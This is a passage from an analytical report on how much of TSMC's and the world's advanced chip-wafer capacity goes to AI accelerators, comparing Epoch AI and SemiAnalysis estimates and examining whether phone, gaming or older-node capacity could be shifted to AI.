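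The N2 figure is lower than TrendForce's estimate that TSMC was starting 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in the first half of the year. Some difference is normal for a new node, because TSMC records revenue only when finished wafers ship, and by then it is starting many more. Forecasts for the end of 2026 mostly range from 80,000 to 100,000 N2 wafers a month, though SemiWiki mentions estimates of up to 140,000.

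N7 capacity matters less for AI because the leading accelerators have moved to newer nodes, though Aschenbrenner included it in his 2024 estimate. N7 lines had spare capacity until recently. Global Semi Research writes that Fab 15B in central Taiwan, which makes 5, 6 and 7 nm chips, long ran at about 70% of capacity but filled up at the end of 2025. It now produces 4,500 to 5,000 wafers a day, or around 140,000 a month.

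Growth on one node can also reduce capacity on another. TSMC is converting some N5 lines to N3, and Global Semi Research expects converting part of Fab 15B to add 25,000 N3 wafers a month within a year. A forecast that adds this gain without subtracting the lost production on the older node double-counts the converted floor space.

The number of wafers sold can differ from capacity, but by 2026 the two were close for the newest nodes. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, SemiAnalysis, 2026) projected that TSMC would use more than 100% of its N3 capacity in the second half of the year. This is possible because capacity is a nominal rating, which TSMC can exceed by running its machines harder and by processing some layers of a wafer in another fab.

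Nobody can measure how far demand exceeds this supply. *The GPU Tsunami* (Bajarin, 2026) gives a "ballpark estimate" that customers want 110 to 120% of available leading-edge capacity. Bajarin's firm, Creative Strategies, sells the model behind the estimate. Beebom's *TSMC hiking 3nm chip prices due to AI demand* cites industry reports that AI demand is nearly three times supply. This larger figure does not reliably show how many more wafers TSMC could sell, because customers often ask for more than they need during a shortage, and some would withdraw their orders at a higher price.

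### What AI used in 2025

Epoch AI has published the most detailed public estimate of AI's share. It estimates that, for accelerators produced in 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 12% of the world's supply of 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers at 3 to 5 nm. They also used more than 90% of the world's supply of both CoWoS packaging and HBM.

Epoch AI calculates the supply figure with the revenue method described above, but adds one-third of 2024's wafers to two-thirds of 2025's to allow for the 16 weeks between processor and shipment. For packaging, it interpolates linearly between analysts' year-end figures for TSMC's monthly capacity, which gives 580,000 to 625,000 wafers over the period. It measures HBM in dollars and derives a figure of $31.6 billion from the memory maker Micron's estimates of the total market.

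On the demand side, Epoch AI estimates how many accelerators each company sold, mostly from the company's revenue and the likely price of each chip. It adds chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not yet sold, then converts the total into wafers using chip size and yield, as in the earlier formula for logic wafers.

Nearly every number in this chain is uncertain, so Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation. It sets a low, a central and a high value for each uncertain input, such as the wafer price or the yield. The simulation draws a random value for each input, with values near the centre more likely, then calculates the shares, and repeats this many times. The result is a median and a 90% interval, which excludes the lowest and highest 5% of results. Epoch AI's later dataset, the AI Chip Components Explorer, uses 10,000 draws, according to its FAQ.

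The inputs to the logic estimate in that dataset have these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a 3 nm wafer | $17,000 | $20,000 | $22,000 |
| Price of a 5 nm wafer | $16,000 | $17,500 | $19,000 |
| TSMC's share of world capacity at 5 nm and below | 85% | 90% | 95% |

The draws are independent, which probably makes the intervals too narrow. If Epoch AI has set the N3 price too low, for example, it may well have set the N5 price too low as well. But independent draws will often pair a low price for one node with a high price for the other, so the errors partly cancel. The intervals also don't account for mistakes in the model, such as a wrong assumption about what a company's inventory contains.

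#### From 12% to 10%

The later dataset gives slightly lower shares for 2025: about 10% of advanced logic, 87% of CoWoS and 90% of HBM. The logic share is lower mainly because the supply estimate is larger. The dataset's quarterly estimates add up to 3.83 million wafers for calendar year 2025, compared with 3.2 to 3.5 million for the earlier, time-shifted period. AI's use comes to about 0.4 million wafers in both cases, which is 12% of the smaller supply and 10% of the larger one.

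The dataset also covers 2024, when the four designers used about 7.1% of a supply of 2.5 million wafers:

| Year | World supply, 3 and 5 nm | Used by the four AI designers | Left for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.50 million | 0.18 million | 2.32 million |
| 2025 | 3.83 million | 0.38 million | 3.45 million |

AI's use of advanced wafers roughly doubled, but AI accounted for only about 15% of the increase in supply. Customers outside the four AI designers received over a million more wafers than the year before. This supports the conclusion drawn from TSMC's revenue that AI chips displaced few other products before 2026. The increase is approximate because Epoch AI applies the same wafer prices to both years and would count a price rise as additional wafers.

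#### How far the estimate could be wrong

Most of the limitations Epoch AI lists could make the estimated logic share too low. The original study did not count unfinished chips for Google and Amazon, which their suppliers hold. Neither version includes accelerators from companies such as Meta, Microsoft, Tesla and Huawei, or the ordinary processors and network chips in AI servers, some of which use the same nodes.

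Yield could change the result more than the price of wafers could. Epoch AI gives a range of 50 to 85%, and the same number of accelerators would have needed 1.7 times as many wafers at 50% yield as at 85%. Replacing Epoch AI's 2025 N3 counts with those of SemiAnalysis would reduce the estimated total supply from TSMC by only about 3%.

Independent estimates agree reasonably well with the number of chips Epoch AI assumes. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, while JP Morgan estimates 192,000. For Google in 2025, Epoch AI's figure is 81,000 and JP Morgan's is 96,000, although JP Morgan's covers all of Broadcom's orders and may include chips for other companies. These comparisons are for packaging, but Epoch AI uses the same chip counts in its logic estimate.

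Even if AI had used twice as many logic wafers as Epoch AI estimates, its share would have been 20 to 24%, still far below its share of packaging and memory. The gap between logic wafers and the other two inputs is therefore much more certain than the 12% figure.

Epoch AI derives logic supply from TSMC's sales, so other customers bought the remaining 88% of wafers. An AI company that wanted them would have had to outbid those customers. For CoWoS, Epoch AI measures TSMC's installed capacity, so some of the unattributed share may have been idle.

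### The move to N3

In 2025, most accelerators were still made on the 5 nm family of processes, while Google's TPU v7 and AMD's MI350 were early chips made on N3. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone likely used more N3 wafers that year than the four AI designers combined.

Chiam and colleagues describe how this changed within a year. Nvidia's Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, uses N3, and so does Amazon's Trainium3. Google greatly increased its orders for TPU v7 and began the transition to TPU v8, which also uses N3. AMD's next accelerator combines parts made on N3 and N2. AI servers also contain a growing number of N3 chips besides the accelerator, such as Nvidia's Vera CPU and the switches that connect the machines.

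Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's N3 wafers in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. Their count includes accelerators, the CPUs that control them and network chips. Most of the rest in 2026 goes to phones and PCs, and phones alone use 437,000 wafers.

These forecasts date from March 2026 and come from a model that SemiAnalysis sells. The free part of the article does not show how many wafers each chip needs. TSMC's results since then are consistent with a rapid increase in AI orders for N3. N3's share of wafer revenue rose from 25% in the first quarter to 33% in the third, and TrendForce's *TSMC’s 3nm Reportedly to Overtake 5nm as Top Revenue Node in 2H26* (2026) attributes N3's growth in the second half largely to Rubin and other AI demand. But TSMC does not publish who bought the N3 wafers, so its results cannot confirm the 60%.

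The 86% estimate for 2027 is a share of N3, which will no longer be TSMC's most advanced line by then. Part of the increase comes from phone makers moving their best chips to N2, which reduces their share of N3 even if they buy as many advanced wafers overall. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026) reports that the 86% could go to AI accelerators, but the estimate also includes CPUs and network chips.

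### Why 12%, 60%, 86% and 68% can all be right

TSMC's own figure for high-performance computing, 68% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, adds another percentage that people may take for AI's share. Each number measures something different:

| Figure | Products counted | Share of what | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% (Epoch AI) | Processors for accelerators from four designers | World supply of 3 to 5 nm wafers | Accelerators produced in 2025 |
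| Just under 60% (Chiam and colleagues) | Accelerators, their host CPUs and network chips | TSMC's N3 wafers | 2026 (forecast) |
| 86% (Chiam and colleagues) | Accelerators, their host CPUs and network chips | TSMC's N3 wafers | 2027 (forecast) |
| 68% (Market Business News) | All high-performance computing, including PCs and consoles | TSMC's total revenue, including packaging | Third quarter of 2026 |

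Converting the 60% to Epoch AI's basis shows how much of the difference is real growth. Suppose TSMC makes 150,000 N3 wafers a month in the first half of 2026 and 175,000 in the second:

N3 wafers in 2026 ≈ 6 × 150,000 + 6 × 175,000 ≈ 1.95 million

AI's N3 wafers ≈ 0.6 × 1.95 million ≈ 1.2 million

At its third-quarter rate, TSMC also makes 2.3 to 2.8 million N5 wafers a year. If TSMC has 90% of the world's capacity at 3 and 5 nm, the world supply at those nodes is about 4.7 to 5.3 million wafers a year. AI's N3 wafers would then be 22 to 25% of that supply.

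This leaves out the AI chips that still use N5. Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwells than Rubins in 2026, so the number is not small. If AI uses another 0.4 million N5 wafers, about as many as it used across both nodes in 2025, its total share rises to around 30%.

On a comparable set of nodes, AI's share rises from about 10% in 2025 to about 30% in 2026. The 60% figure is higher because it covers only N3. Some of the rise from 10% to 30% occurs because SemiAnalysis counts CPUs and network chips and Epoch AI does not. Even so, AI would be slightly ahead of the 25% that Aschenbrenner projected for 2026.

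The 68% figure is the least useful of the four for measuring AI's use of fabs, because it is a share of revenue and covers much more than AI. Creative Strategies' *The Reordering To AI/HPC* projects that Nvidia, TSMC's largest AI customer, will account for 22% of TSMC's revenue in 2026, or about $33 billion. That would be about a third of the revenue from the high-performance computing category, and part of it is for packaging rather than fabrication.

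For an AI company placing an order, AI's share of N3 capacity is the most relevant figure, because a chip designed for one node can't be made on another without being redesigned. Rubin needs N3 wafers, so a surplus on N5 would not increase its production. Over several years the broader figure is more relevant, since companies can design new chips for other nodes and TSMC can convert its lines.

### Capacity outside TSMC

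Epoch AI assumes that TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced capacity, which would leave about 10% for all other manufacturers. The 90% figure is based on analysts' estimates, some of which may include 7 nm production.

Revenue provides a rough check on TSMC's share of advanced capacity. In the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC had 72% of foundry revenue, Samsung 7% and China's SMIC 5.3%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share*. TSMC's revenue that quarter was about $33.7 billion, so Samsung's foundry business earned about $3.3 billion. TSMC earned $18.1 billion from N3 and N5 alone. Even if all of Samsung's foundry revenue had come from equally advanced nodes, TSMC would have earned 85% of the two companies' combined revenue from those nodes. Samsung also makes older chips, so TSMC's actual share is higher. But Samsung may charge less per wafer, so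 its share of wafers could be larger than its share of revenue.

#### Samsung

Samsung can make both processors and HBM and offers to package them together, but Counterpoint Research writes that it is still working to improve the yield of its 2 nm process. Bajarin also names advanced-node yield as a weakness. Neither gives a percentage, and without one, Samsung's wafer count is a poor guide to how many large AI dies it could deliver, because low yields affect large dies most.

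Samsung has some AI customers. Tesla has chosen it to make two chips, AI5 and AI6, though TSMC will make them as well. Chiam and colleagues say Samsung has also entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain. Bajarin considers the orders from Tesla and the accelerator designer Groq encouraging, but not yet evidence that Samsung can produce in volume. Part of Samsung's 4 nm capacity already serves AI indirectly, by making the control chips at the base of the newest HBM stacks.

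#### Intel

Intel's most advanced process in production is 18A, which competes with TSMC's N2. Borecraft's blog post *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* reports that the industry believes Intel's 18A line at Fab 52 in Arizona will produce at most around 40,000 wafers a month. That would equal about a tenth of TSMC's present output on N5 and newer nodes. The line's current output is probably lower.

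Very little of this capacity is available to AI companies so far. Intel makes its own processors on 18A, and its revenue from outside foundry customers remains small. Bajarin expects these customers to start with Intel's packaging, since they can use it without trusting an unproven process with their most important chip. This would relieve a shortage of CoWoS but would not add any processors.

#### SMIC and Huawei

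SMIC manufactures Huawei's Ascend accelerators on a 7 nm-class process. Export controls prevent it from buying EUV machines, so it prints the finest layers in several passes with older lithography machines. Each additional pass takes machine time and can introduce defects. SMIC's production of these chips does not belong in the 3 to 5 nm totals above because the process is 7 nm-class.

Neither company publishes its advanced wafer volumes or yields, so any worldwide estimate has a large gap. SMIC's total revenue puts a loose upper limit on its revenue from advanced chips. Its 5.3% market share corresponds to about $2.5 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, less than a third of TSMC's revenue from N3 alone. Counterpoint Research attributes SMIC's growth to Chinese demand for consumer electronics and to new capacity for 300 mm wafers, so accelerators probably made up only part of that revenue.

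Imports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) suggest how many accelerators Chinese companies hoped to make. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Samsung exported about 7 million HBM stacks to China in December 2024, just before US export controls took effect. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four stacks, so this would be enough for 1.75 million 910Bs, though it doesn't show that SMIC could make that many working processors.

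### How much stands in Taiwan

All of TSMC's current N3 production is in Taiwan, most of it at the Fab 18 complex in the south of the island. Global Semi Research counts eight production phases there with a standard capacity of 25,000 wafers a month each, or 200,000 in total when all eight are fully running. TSMC does not plan to start N3 production in Arizona until the second half of 2027, or in Japan until 2028. Its first N2 fabs are also in Taiwan, in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung.

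The main exception is the 5 nm family, which includes the 4 nm chips TSMC already makes in Arizona. AMD has said they cost 5 to 20% more than the same chips from Taiwan. If the Arizona fab has the standard capacity of 25,000 wafers a month, it accounts for 5 to 6% of TSMC's output on N5 and newer nodes. Taiwan would then have about 95% of TSMC's advanced production and, with TSMC making 90% of the world total, about 85% of the world's.

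The dependence is greater for the newest accelerators than these averages suggest. Rubin, TPU v7 and Trainium3 all need N3 wafers from TSMC, and in late 2026 no fab outside Taiwan could supply those wafers.

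## How much chip production can be moved from games and phones to AI?

As Shulman pointed out, redirecting chip production to AI can add less as AI's share of the suitable capacity grows. AI chips used about 10% of the world's 3 to 5 nm wafers in 2025, so their output could in principle have grown by a factor of 10. At a share of about 30% in 2026, the maximum factor is 3.3. On N3 alone, where AI takes just under 60%, it is 1.7, and it falls to 1.2 if AI reaches the 86% that Chiam and colleagues forecast for 2027.

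These factors assume that everyone else stops buying advanced chips. How much production AI companies can obtain depends on which nodes other products use, how many wafers the makers of those products give up, and how TSMC divides its capacity.

### How a fab switches products

A fab can switch a production line from phone processors to accelerators on the same node without rebuilding it. TSMC already has the masks for any accelerator it is producing, so it can use them on the next batch of wafers. Wafers already on the line will still become phone chips, so the first extra accelerators leave the fab months later and then need packaging.

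Moving a chip design to another node takes much longer, because the designer has to adapt the circuits, order new masks and test the first chips. Patel estimates a lead time of more than a year for designs on N2.

Customers also reserve wafers in advance, so TSMC usually has to wait for one customer to reduce its order before it can give the capacity to another. According to Patel, Apple has traditionally ordered about 10% more than it expected to need, then cut the order during the year. TSMC can give the canceled wafers to other customers without breaking a commitment.

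### Gaming chips

Nvidia's GeForce RTX 50 graphics cards use the same 5 nm family of processes as its Blackwell accelerators, so TSMC can switch wafers from one to the other. Most console chips are on older nodes. The PlayStation 5 and Xbox Series X came out in 2020 with AMD processors on N7, and Samsung makes the processor for Nintendo's Switch 2.

Nvidia does not publish how many wafers its gaming chips use, but its revenue allows a rough estimate. In 2025, it paid TSMC about 11 cents for each dollar of sales. The figure for gaming is probably higher, because gaming chips earn less per wafer than accelerators do. With 25 cents as an assumed upper value, gaming revenue of $16.0 billion and a price of $17,500 per wafer:

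gaming wafers in 2025 ≈ (0.11 to 0.25) × $16.0 billion / $17,500 ≈ 100,000 to 230,000

Accelerators used about 380,000 advanced wafers that year, and ending GeForce production would have freed enough logic wafers to make 26 to 60% more accelerators. But accelerators already used about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so their output could have grown by only about 11% (1/0.9 ≈ 1.11) even if their designers had bought the rest.

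Consoles probably use fewer wafers. If each console needs a 300 mm² processor, a wafer holds about 188 dies, of which 160 are good at an assumed yield of 85%. At assumed sales of 20 million consoles a year, that requires about 125,000 wafers a year, or 10,000 a month. These assumptions are round numbers, but an error of a factor of two would not matter much, because the wafers are made on N7, which cannot be used to make Blackwell or Rubin chips.

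By late 2026, gaming had become a small part of Nvidia's business. The Edge Computing category, which includes GeForce cards and workstation products, made up only 7.1% of revenue in the quarter to October, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026). The same calculation for the category's $8.2 billion of sales gives 52,000 to 117,000 wafers for the quarter, or 210,000 to 470,000 a year. Moving all of them to AI would add 13 to 29% to the roughly 1.6 million advanced wafers that AI uses in 2026. The estimate is probably too high for gaming, because the category includes other products. The wafers would also make more Blackwells, while accelerator designers are moving to N3.

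#### Did Nvidia cut gaming production in 2026?

Several reports claim that Nvidia has cut or plans to cut production of gaming graphics cards, but all of them come from leaks or unnamed sources, and Nvidia has not confirmed any cuts. Most attribute the cuts to a memory shortage. Sims (2025), in *Nvidia could slash GeForce RTX 50 production by up to 40%*, repeated a claim from Board Channels, a Chinese distribution forum, that Nvidia was considering a 30 to 40% cut in the first half of 2026. A second outlet gave no percentage but named the RTX 5070 Ti and 5060 Ti, both with 16 GB of memory. In January, TweakTown's *NVIDIA has reportedly cut GeForce RTX GPU supply by up to 20%* (2026) cited a leaker who put the cut so far at 15 to 20%, along with other reports that Nvidia was shifting towards 8 GB cards.

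Kundu (2026), in *Nvidia is reportedly cutting RTX 50-series production to focus on AI demand*, reports the same 15 to 20% cut but a different cause. Its unnamed sources blamed "vastly overbooked AI sales" and expected Nvidia to stop making the RTX 5060, one of its cheapest cards, for at least six months. Such a pause fits poorly with a plan to save memory, since TweakTown lists the 5060 among the 8 GB models that Nvidia planned to favour.

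The choice of cards therefore points mostly, though not consistently, to memory, and so does later evidence. Murtaza (2026) reports in *Micron reportedly ends production of 2GB GDDR7* that Micron stopped making both of its 2 GB chips of GDDR7, the graphics memory in RTX 50 cards, in September, only months after increasing their production. According to another Board Channels report, relayed on 1 December by Faisal (2026) in *Nvidia Reportedly Cuts Gaming GPU Supply by Up to 30%*, Nvidia told its partners to expect 20 to 30% fewer gaming GPUs from November to January. The cut may apply only to China.

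The clearest claim that Nvidia is directly redirecting gaming chips concerns the RTX 5090, its most powerful gaming card. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly halts GeForce RTX 5090 production* cites two leakers who say that Nvidia will now use the card's GB202 chip only in data-centre and professional products. If they are right, Nvidia is moving finished chips between products without needing to change the wafers. But GB202 uses GDDR7 memory rather than HBM, so it cannot replace the Blackwell processors in a large training cluster. Cards that use it do avoid the queue for HBM and CoWoS.

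Nvidia's sales show no sign of a collapse in gaming. Revenue outside the data centre rose by 14% from the previous quarter and 42% from a year earlier. Higher prices or growth in workstation products could hide a fall in the number of gaming chips, so the reported cuts may still have happened. But even a 20% cut would free at most about 8,000 wafers a month by the estimate above, compared with TSMC's output of 190,000 to 237,000 on the 5 nm family.

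### Phones and PCs

Phones are the largest remaining source of N3 wafers that could be moved to AI. The N3 process produces Apple's iPhone processors and the best phone chips from Qualcomm and MediaTek. It also produces Apple's M3 to M5 processors for Macs and Intel's Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake processors for PCs. Chiam and colleagues call phones a possible "release valve" for AI because phone makers may give up wafers when their sales weaken.

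Chiam and colleagues expected higher memory prices to reduce demand for phone chips. When memory costs more, phones cost more to build, phone makers raise their prices, and people buy fewer phones. In March 2026, phone makers' orders still assumed that unit sales would grow by a low single-digit percentage, but Chiam and colleagues already saw signs of a low double-digit fall. If sales fell by 12% instead of growing by 3%, phone makers would need about 15% fewer chips than they had ordered.

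Chiam and colleagues estimate how many accelerators TSMC could make if 5% or 25% of the 437,000 N3 wafers planned for phones in 2026 went to AI instead. The other rows in the table below scale their 25% case. The last column uses Patel's estimate that one gigawatt of Rubin capacity needs 55,000 N3 wafers.

| Share of phone wafers moved | N3 wafers | Extra Rubin GPUs | Or extra TPU v7s | Rubin capacity |
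|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22,000 | 0.1 million | 0.3 million | 0.4 gigawatts |
| 15% | 66,000 | 0.4 million | 0.9 million | 1.2 gigawatts |
| 25% | 109,000 | 0.7 million | 1.5 million | 2.0 gigawatts |
| 100% | 437,000 | 2.8 million | 6.0 million | 7.9 gigawatts |

The 25% case comes to 6.4 Rubins per wafer, far fewer than the 15 to 25 expected if each accelerator uses two H100-sized dies. The estimate probably includes the N3 wafers needed for the CPUs and network chips that accompany each Rubin, and it may also allow for low yields. At 6.4 per wafer, a gigawatt would power about 350,000 Rubins at 2.8 kW each, including each one's share of the servers and cooling. That is plausible, but both inputs come from SemiAnalysis, so it only shows that the firm's numbers are consistent with each other.

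Moving a quarter of the phone wafers to AI would supply the N3 chips for about two gigawatts, or one $100 billion cluster at Patel's price. Moving all of them would add only 7.9 gigawatts, while Patel expects the United States alone to add about 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026. Either way, AI companies would still need to find the memory and packaging.

#### Did phone makers give up wafers?

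TSMC's revenue from phones fell by 11% in the first quarter of 2026 and by 4% in the second, according to its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) and *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). It rose by 10% in the third quarter, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026). Phone revenue in the three quarters was about $9.3 billion, $8.8 billion and $9.8 billion.

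The rise does not show that demand for phones recovered. Phone makers buy many of their chips in the third quarter for autumn models, and revenue was still slightly below that of a year earlier. The newest phone chips also use N2, which costs more per wafer. Still, the figures do not fit a fall of anywhere near 25% in advanced phone wafers.

One reason may be that expensive memory hurts sales of cheap phones most. TSMC said the pressure was on consumer and "price-sensitive" markets. Cheap phones mostly use chips from older nodes, so a 12% drop in phone sales could free much less than 12% of the N3 wafers.

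PCs may free up even less capacity for AI accelerators, because makers of server CPUs may want any N3 wafers that PC makers stop ordering. TSMC reported that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, were increasing demand for CPUs in data centres. Wafers used for these CPUs would still serve AI data centres but would not add accelerators.

#### Apple's move to N2

Apple can free N3 wafers without selling fewer phones by moving its new chips to N2. Patel says Apple took most of TSMC's N3 output in 2025, though elsewhere in the interview he puts its share at about half. He expects Apple to take most of the N2 wafers in 2026, close to half in 2027, and a much smaller share after that.

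Phone chips suit a new node better than accelerators do, because a new process usually has more defects and a larger die is more likely to contain one. At an illustrative 0.3 defects per square centimetre, the simple yield formula gives 74% good dies at 100 mm² but 9% at 814 mm². Phone makers can therefore start on a node while most accelerator designers wait for it to mature. AMD is an exception and will use N2 for part of its next accelerator, which Patel considers a risk to its schedule.

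Apple leaves N3 wafers to AI companies only because TSMC has built new N2 production lines for Apple to use. TSMC expects N2 output to more than double in 2027, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (2026), so phone makers can keep moving off N3. AI companies will soon compete for the newer lines too. Patel says that the first customer for A16, a version of N2, will be an AI company rather than Apple.

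Dwarkesh Patel asked whether AI companies could pay TSMC to remove Apple from N2 altogether. Dylan Patel thought they could not, and expected them to pay in advance for additional capacity instead. He thought TSMC might give Apple slightly less than it ordered, reasoning that Apple would not need it all. Apple would then lose the spare wafers it used to order as a precaution.

#### Is there anything left to redirect?

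In the same interview, Patel said there was no more capacity to move from phones and PCs to AI. But his own firm's article, published the same month, calls phones a release valve. Taken literally, his statement also conflicts with the firm's numbers, in which about 40% of N3 wafers in 2026 still go to products other than AI, including 437,000 for phones.

The disagreement looks smaller when compared with AI's needs. The 25% case, which Chiam and colleagues call extreme, adds 109,000 wafers to the roughly 1.2 million that AI already uses on N3, a 9% increase. AI companies have been expanding far faster than that. Patel was discussing how to increase chip production through 2030, and a one-time gain of 9% hardly matters over that period. It could still matter a great deal to a single developer that needs another gigawatt within the year.

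### Turning 5 nm lines into 3 nm lines

TSMC can also move capacity between nodes. It told investors in April 2026 that it had historically stopped adding capacity to a node once the node reached its target, but that it was now expanding N3 to meet demand from AI. It was building new fabs, converting N5 machines in Tainan to N3, and using what it called "flexible capacity support" among N7, N5 and N3. An N7 line can process some layers of an N3 chip, but not all of them.

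The falling share of N5 in TSMC's revenue might suggest that conversion has already reduced N5 production. It dropped from 36% in the first quarter of 2026 to 33% in the second and 28% in the third. But TSMC's total revenue grew quickly over the same period. If wafers brought in 87% of revenue throughout, the amounts by node were as follows, in billions of dollars:

| Quarter of 2026 | N7 | N5 | N3 | N2 |
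|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.1 | 11.2 | 7.8 | not reported |
| Second | 3.8 | 11.5 | 10.5 | 1.0 |
| Third | 4.1 | 11.4 | 13.4 | 3.3 |

N5 revenue barely changed. TSMC may have raised N5 prices and shipped fewer wafers, but the figures do not show a large transfer of capacity from N5 to N3 so far. Most of N3's growth must have come from other sources, such as new machines, higher prices and greater output from existing lines.

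Converting an N5 line to N3 can also take wafers away from AI. Blackwell uses the 5 nm family, and even a gigawatt of Rubin needs about 6,000 5 nm wafers, according to Patel. An N3 wafer probably takes more machine time than an N5 wafer, so a converted line would make fewer wafers. If the line had been making Blackwells, AI companies would gain better chips but lose some of the older ones. They would gain more if it had been making gaming or phone chips.

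### Could older nodes make accelerators?

Dwarkesh Patel suggested using TSMC's N7 lines, which AI companies have largely stopped using. He estimated that TSMC could make about as many wafers on N7 as on N3, or 150,000 a month. He compared Nvidia's 2020 A100 accelerator, which used N7, with a Blackwell at the same numerical precision and found the Blackwell only about three times as fast. Some of that difference came from better design, which Nvidia could repeat on N7. Even if an N7 wafer provided half as much computation as a newer one, he argued, the old lines might add 50 to 100 gigawatts of AI capacity.

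Patel's own wafer figures imply a smaller total. N7 lines would produce 1.8 million wafers a year. If each wafer provides half the computation of an N3 wafer, that output would equal 900,000 N3 wafers, enough for about 16 gigawatts of Rubin chips. Reaching 50 to 100 gigawatts would take three to six years of N7 production, even if every wafer went to AI. The large fab complex that makes N7 chips filled up at the end of 2025, so the lines are not idle.

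#### The loss in arithmetic

Accelerators calculate with numbers of different lengths, including 16 bits (FP16), 8 bits (FP8) and 4 bits (FP4). Shorter numbers are less precise but let a chip do more calculations per second. The A100 performs 312 trillion FP16 operations a second. Patel puts Blackwell at 1,000 to 2,000 trillion and Rubin at about 5,000 trillion.

Comparing whole accelerators overstates the difference between wafers, because the A100 has one large die while Blackwell and Rubin have two. Per die, Blackwell is 1.6 to 3.2 times as fast as the A100, and Rubin is about 8 times as fast. If an N7 accelerator were no faster than the A100, a year's N7 output would match about 4 gigawatts of Rubin instead of 16.

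Patel objects that FP16 is the wrong measure. Nvidia designed the A100 for FP16, Hopper for FP8, and Rubin mainly for FP4 and FP6. A new N7 chip could also use the shorter formats, so this part of the gap comes from the A100's older design, not its node. The loss that a new design could not recover is somewhere between Dwarkesh Patel's factor of two and Rubin's factor of eight.

#### The loss in communication

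Patel's main objection is that large models run on many chips at once, and data moves much more slowly between chips than within them. He gives rough speeds for each level. At those speeds, moving 10 gigabytes takes:

| Route | Speed | Time for 10 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Within a chip | at least 10 terabytes a second | 1 millisecond or less |
| Between chips in a rack | about 1 terabyte a second | 10 milliseconds |
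| Between racks | about 100 gigabytes a second | 100 milliseconds |

A newer node fits more computing into each chip, so more of the data can move within a chip, which is faster than moving between chips. An N7 system would need more chips for the same work and would lose time moving more data between them, in addition to doing less arithmetic per chip.

As evidence, Patel cites the performance of two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5, on Hopper and Blackwell. He says that when generating text at 100 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one), Blackwell's performance is about 20 times Hopper's, although its arithmetic performance is only two or three times as high. He does not give details of the test.

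But Hopper and Blackwell use the same process node, as he says, so smaller transistors explain none of the 20-fold gap. If arithmetic accounts for a factor of two to three, a factor of 7 to 10 remains for networking, memory and software. Much of this probably comes from the increase in the number of chips that can exchange data at high speed, from 8 in a Hopper server to 72 in a Blackwell rack. DeepSeek ran its model on 160 GPUs, which would need 20 Hopper servers connected by slow links but only three Blackwell racks.

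Designers could use a rack-wide network with N7 chips as well. Patel accepts that some of the improvements would carry over, and that N7 accelerators could join more dies in one package, as Huawei has done. He argues that 3 nm chips would keep their lead because designers could do the same with them, and that some of Rubin's features would be impossible on N7. Both points are reasonable, but the 20-fold gap still mostly measures the value of better connections between chips, rather than the disadvantage of the older node.

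The test also concerns running a model for users, who want each answer quickly. The gap is probably smaller in training, where developers can process many examples together and overlap some of the communication with calculation. But training increasingly includes reinforcement learning, in which the model generates large amounts of text and learns from the results, and this part is more like the test.

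Packaging and memory may be a greater obstacle than speed. N7 accelerators would still need HBM and CoWoS packaging, and more packages for the same amount of computation. They would ease a shortage of N3 wafers but increase demand for two other scarce inputs. Patel considers large-scale production on N7 unlikely, but does not rule it out if computing becomes valuable enough to justify the extra cost and electricity.

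### How TSMC divides its wafers

TSMC sells most of its capacity through long-term relationships, so an AI company doesn't automatically get a phone maker's wafers by offering more money. Chiam and colleagues call TSMC a "kingmaker" and say that AI customers have clear priority over consumer electronics in 2026. AI chips are larger and need more complex packaging, so they bring in more money, and they account for most of TSMC's growth. But TSMC says "we do not pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers."

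Patel adds that TSMC prefers to give wafers to CPUs over AI accelerators because it expects steadier growth from CPUs. Amazon, for instance, uses N3 for both its Graviton CPU and its Trainium accelerator, and Patel says TSMC is more eager to supply the Graviton wafers. He says TSMC also favors AMD's CPUs over its GPUs.

The reason would be that TSMC has to pay for a production line long before it knows how long demand will last. Developing a new node, building the capacity and reaching full production now takes five to seven years, according to TSMC. Suppose that a line could run for ten years and a CPU customer would fill it throughout. An AI customer has a 60% chance of doing the same, but a 40% chance of leaving after three years:

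expected use by the AI customer = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2 years

If nobody else took over the line, the AI customer would have to pay 39% more per wafer (10/7.2) for TSMC to earn the same revenue. The probabilities are invented, but TSMC has experienced sudden declines, such as the 2023 slump.

AI customers can reduce this risk by paying a deposit or signing an order they cannot cancel. Patel thinks Nvidia secured most of the N3 supply for AI this way. It committed well before Google and Amazon, some of whose own chips were late. Dwarkesh Patel recalled a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia would have more than 70% of N3 capacity in 2027. If AI takes 86% in total, about 16% would remain for Google, Amazon, AMD and every other AI customer.

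According to Patel, Google asked TSMC for more TPUs too late. In the third quarter of 2025, it raised its orders several times within six weeks, largely because it had agreed to sell TPUs to Anthropic, and it had to explain the sudden increase to TSMC. It then asked for still more as demand for its own Gemini models grew. TSMC replied that it was sold out and could offer perhaps 5 to 10% more for 2026. Google has since had to fill some of its data centres with Nvidia's GPUs. Patel inferred this account from data on wafer orders and data-centre contracts and calls it a "narrative I've spun myself", so the motives he gives are less certain than the order of events.

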